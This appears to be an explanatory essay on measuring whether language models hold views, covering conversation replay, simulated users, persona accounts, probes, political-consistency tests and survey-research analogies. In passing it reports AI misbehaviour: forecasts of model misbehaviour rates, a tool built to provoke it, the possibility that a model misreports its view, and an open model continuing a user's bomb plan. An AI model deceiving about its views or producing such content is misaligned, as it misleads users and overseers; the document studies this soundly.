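Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. An AI judge then saw a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses.

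Evaluators outside OpenAI don't have access to its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often OpenAI's models misbehave. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviors most closely linked to agents, which are rare in those older chats.

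Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For 11 models, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehavior (a rank correlation of 0.97). Two such different tests may agree because some models are safer in general, or because common failures, such as making things up, dominate both scores. Neither ranking was checked against real conversations with the other companies' models.

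Developers with no suitable conversations to replay can simulate the users as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested customer-service agents on simulated customers, and the scores correlated at 0.74 with scores from real customers. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four versions of an agent. The simulated customers also wrote far more. Only 22.4% of their conversations contained 50 or fewer words from the customer, compared with 89.0% of real conversations.

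These forecasts cover misbehavior, but the method could be extended to political stances and values. OpenAI says replay can measure behaviors that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A political bias rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, would be above that threshold.

No study has compared all four measures (the first answer, the sampled distribution, the forced choice and the answer after challenge) with what the same model tells users after its release. Replay would suit such a study because the saved conversations include real users' challenges as well as their questions. The main difficulty is finding enough conversations on charged political topics. If such prompts were 0.05% of traffic, as in the invented example, 1.3 million random conversations would contain about 650, or six or seven for each of OpenAI's 100 topics. Researchers would have to search for conversations on each topic,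 and only the developers can search the private ones.

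## Does a model have a view for an evaluation to find?

Comparing the four measures with what a model tells its users would show how often they agree, but not what is being measured. GPT-4o ranked countries by the value of their people's lives when it had to choose between them, but answered "No preference" for every pair when that option was available. An evaluator needs some idea of what a view would be in a language model before calling either response its real view.

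A language model's view could be a stable pattern in its choices, a trait of the character it plays, or one of many perspectives it can take depending on the context. It could also be a state inside the model that its answers may not accurately reflect. Some researchers doubt that models have views in any of these senses.

### A stable habit of choosing

On the least demanding account, a view is a stable disposition to answer and act in certain ways. *AI Revealed Preferences* defines preferences this way and takes no position on whether models have experiences. If a model regularly chooses to explain concepts rather than recommend products, then by this definition it prefers explaining concepts, whatever goes on inside it.

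Economists often treat people's preferences the same way. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the theory behind this. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices follow certain rules, such as never choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, an observer can describe that person as maximizing expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities. Behaviourists treat these probabilities and utilities as a summary of the choices, while mentalists think beliefs and desires are real mental states that cause the choices.

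A summary of a model's choices covers only the setting in which it made them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models wrote 400 essays on anything they liked, and an AI judge labeled 336 of them "contemplative". The most common topic was memory. But when the models had free time with a web browser and programming tools, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The behaviourist can say that a model has one preference for writing and another for free time with tools, but can't conclude from either what the model likes in general.

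*Do LLMs Have Desires?* uses a stricter standard, reserving "desire" for something that motivates behavior, and concludes that paired choices alone are no evidence of a human-like value system. The two works disagree less about the data than about how much something must affect behavior to count as a preference.

### The character and the model behind it

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays a character. Its instructions and the conversation so far describe the character, and the model continues the text as that character probably would. On this account, the character can have opinions, but the model behind it has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions", and no authentic voice for a clever question to bring out. Pressing a model past a refusal changes the context the character is responding to, so the straight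 answer that follows is still the character's, not a hidden opinion of the model's.

The authors illustrate this with a game of 20 questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes/no questions about it. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits every earlier answer, so it had never settled on one. (It could have, if it had written the object down in hidden reasoning first.)

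Repeated sampling applies the same test to opinions, often with a different result. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, each model gave the same judgment all 21 times on most of the 240 moral stories. This is compatible with the role-play account, since a well-defined character would also judge consistently, but it means the character's opinions on those stories are stable enough to measure.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before assistant training, which develops one character far more than any other. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, someone who asks Claude about abortion is asking the Assistant, which the paper likens to a character in a story the model is writing.

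*AI Revealed Preferences* points out that models avoid tedious work even though a helpful assistant has no reason to, and suggests that they have "private" preferences that nobody trained into them. But the Assistant character developed from human writing, in which people often complain about tedious work, so the dislike could be part of the character.

Whether the Assistant's opinions are also the model's may depend on how far that character has taken over the model. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this and reports an informal test in which two open models wrote the user's side of a conversation. Qwen 3 32B could still write as a user, and when the user's message began with a plan to build a bomb, Qwen continued the plan much more reliably than it would have as the assistant. Gemma 4 31B mostly repeated one word endlessly or switched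 to writing an assistant's reply.

By this test, the Assistant has taken over more of Gemma than of Qwen. But a model that can't imitate a user may only have lost the ability to write like one, and the post gives only a few examples. An evaluator could test opinions more directly by having a model complete a user's message that starts "I think abortion should be". If the completions took many different positions while the assistant always declined to take one, the neutrality would be specific to the assistant character.

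### Perspectives that the context selects

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, think that even "character" is too narrow a term. Models also learn from log files and from code that thousands of people wrote, and these have a perspective without being anyone's character. Every prompt selects some perspective, including an evaluator's question.

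In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 two questionnaires about values after unrelated text, such as a chat about chess or a paragraph about reggae. In other runs, they wrote the questions as computer code. They shuffled the answer options 50 times for each context. The topic of the chat and the format of the text each produced statistically significant changes in the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural values. For example, questions written in C++ produced lower scores for benevolence than questions in a chat.

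A significant change can be small, though, and all ten scores can change while benevolence still scores higher than power in every context. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes hardly changed when they varied the language or labels, or added typing errors. The experiment therefore shows that context can change a model's scores, but not that context alone determines them.

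Kovač and colleagues propose studying how a model's values change with context instead of trying to determine what they are. For one of their measures, *controllability*, they tell the model to hold certain values. They then score every value from 0 to 1 and subtract the average for the other values from the average for the chosen ones. If the chosen values average 0.8 and the rest 0.5, the result is 0.3. For a model that ignored the instructions, the result would average about 0 over all the values tried.

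### A state inside the model

If a view is an internal state that causes a model's answers, those answers can misrepresent it, just as a voter can lie to a pollster. Keeling and Street examine one such state, the degree of belief. Researchers estimate it by asking a model how confident it is, by counting how often it gives each answer when sampled repeatedly, or by reading the probability it assigns to a token such as "Yes". Keeling and Street argue that all three methods could fail even if models do have degrees of belief.

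When a model states its confidence, that statement is one random draw from several it could have given. If the model is sampled repeatedly, the share of samples that give each answer depends on the sampling settings. Keeling and Street think that a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded is the least arbitrary choice, because training typically uses that temperature. But they know of no mechanism that would make the shares match the model's degrees of belief, even with those settings.

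Token probabilities raise another problem, because they attach to words while beliefs attach to claims. Suppose an evaluator asks whether a policy reduces crime, and the next token is "Yes" with probability 40%, "Sure" 10%, "No" 30%, "Probably" 12% and something irrelevant 8%. Three rules that Keeling and Street consider give three degrees of belief:

| Rule | Calculation | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
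| Count only "Yes" | 40% | 40% |
| Add words that mean the same | 40% + 10% | 50% |
| Divide by all clear answers | 50% / (50% + 30%) | 62.5% |

None of the rules covers the answer "Probably", and rewording the question changes the probabilities. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have degrees of belief, but that this is unproven.

Researchers can also study a model with a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from the model's internal activity. Probes can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, but Keeling and Street argue that this doesn't show that models have beliefs. A probe could get the same result from a model's desires, if those desires happened to line up with the truth.

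A later experiment gives this objection some force. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict how much each model favored a task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with Gemma's preferences at 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94. Although the probe had learned only from choices between tasks, it also scored true statements higher than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. A probe that detects truth may therefore have picked up something other than belief.

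Gilg and colleagues then pushed Gemma's internal activity in the probe's direction while the model read one task and in the opposite direction while it read the other. Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% when they reversed the push. Random directions had no effect. This is strong evidence that something inside Gemma causes its choices, although the method had no comparable effect on Qwen.

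It is less clear whose preferences these are. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the probe trained on the Assistant still weakly predicted them (0.24). The two characters seem to share part of the mechanism for favoring one task over another and to use it to favor different tasks. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underlying all the characters. When they compared the Assistant with a version of Qwen trained to be a sadist, a probe for one was almost useless for the other.

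The experiment also can't show that a model's choices fail to reflect a deeper preference, because the probe was trained on those choices. Evidence for that would be an internal state that predicted the model's behavior better than its answers did.

### Four tests for a view

Whichever account is right, four kinds of evidence would make it more reasonable to say that a model has a view, though none is enough alone: the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded, its answers to related questions are coherent, it keeps its answer across conversations, and the answer affects what it does.

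| Test | What could pass it without a view |
|---|---|
| Same answer across wordings | A model that agrees with every statement |
| Coherence across related questions | A model told to answer as one party's candidate |
| Persistence across conversations | GPT-4o's "random" number, which was 42 in 78% of calls |
| Effect on action | A fixed rule, such as refusing to fund any political party |

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, combined the first two tests to assess political views. In their terms, a model has a *political bias* if it reliably takes a side on individual policies. It has a *political worldview* if its positions are also consistent across related policies or with one political leaning.

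The researchers took 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They counted a statement only if the model's answers passed every check. A model that agreed that the state should tax fuel more, to use an invented example, also had to agree with a paraphrase and disagree that the state should tax fuel less. Its answer had to stay the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answer labels, and it had to be clearly one-sided over 30 samples.

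The researchers also gave 50 of the statements, with their variants, to six students. The table shows how closely answers to the original statements matched answers to the variants, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and −1 is perfect reversal.

| | Paraphrase (ideal 1) | Added "not" (ideal −1) | Opposite statement (ideal −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
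| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B answered paraphrased statements as consistently as the students did, but it was far worse at reversing its answer when a statement was reversed. A test that used only paraphrases would have missed this difference. The students weren't perfectly consistent either, so an evaluator who required perfect consistency would have to conclude that some people have no political views.

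On the reliable statements, the larger models sided more with left-wing parties. They supported the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law-and-order policies. They took no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models were politically biased but had a consistent worldview on only a few issues.

Consistency with one side of politics is a demanding standard, since a voter can want both generous welfare and strict policing without contradiction. The models tested are also several years old, and they had to agree or disagree, with no neutral option. The distinction is still useful. An evaluator who finds that a model reliably supports higher fuel taxes has found a bias in this sense, but needs to check whether its positions are consistently left-wing before saying that the model "is left-wing".

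### People also answer without a view

Survey researchers met the same problem in people. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse concluded that many of them had no attitude to the policy and had answered only because they were asked.

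John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a different explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). Most people have reasons on both sides of an issue, and they answer from whichever reasons come to mind at that moment. The question's wording or an earlier question can affect which reasons those are, so someone's answer can change from one interview to the next without being random.

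Both explanations can produce 13 in 20. Suppose 30% of people always give the same answer and the other 70% toss a coin. The share on the same side twice is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

If instead everyone leans one way and gives their usual answer 77% of the time, it is

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

Two interviews with each person aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A hundred could be, but people would remember their earlier answers or change their minds between interviews.

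A model can answer the same question afresh thousands of times. Huang and Zhang's models gave 21 identical answers on most of the stories. A model that gave its usual answer 77% of the time would do this less than 1% of the time. Where their answers were identical, the models resembled people with fixed opinions more than people who lean one way.

The comparison is only approximate, because repeating a prompt changes only the random choice of tokens, while a person asked again on another day has had new conversations and read more news. The closest equivalent for a model is the same question asked in two contexts. When Timoneda's liberal and conservative users asked about abortion, for example, DeepSeek leaned toward each user's side when it took a position. Even a model that gives the same answer every time a prompt is repeated can change its answer with the context, much as Zaller and Feldman's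 respondents did.

People can also notice that they have contradicted themselves, settle on one answer and keep it. A model can do this within a conversation, but unless the product gives it a memory, it starts the next one without the correction.

### One view or several dispositions?

The best argument against a single real view is that each measure samples a different disposition. If the measures were imperfect readings of one view, they should mostly agree, and often they don't. The open models Abels and colleagues tested gave weight to their partner's money in simple choices but not in games. Most of the self-descriptions Contreras collected had little relation to how people rated the same models' replies. Calling one of these results the real view would only favor one setting over the others.

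But some dispositions hold across very different settings. All six models Timoneda tested condemned Nazism, whatever the user thought. The preferences that Slama and colleagues measured predicted the models' advice and refusals in other conversations. Responses this consistent probably have a common cause.

The direction of a preference may also be more stable than its strength. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a small study of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 liked and disliked the same tasks, but sometimes to very different degrees. That could explain why forced choices recover a broad order of outcomes but do badly at ranking outcomes the model values similarly.

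Evaluators have to ask separately for each topic whether a model has a view. A model can have a view on whether the Nazis were evil and none on whether abortion should be legal, just as a person can have firm opinions about schools and none about fuel taxes. Someone who thinks models never have views can accept the same evidence, say "disposition" instead of "view", and predict the same answers. The choice of word matters more when judging honesty, because a model can misreport its view only if it has an internal state that differs from the report.

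By these tests, GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country isn't a view. The ranking didn't persist when the choices included a neutral option, and neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested whether it would affect what GPT-4o does when lives in different countries depend on its work.
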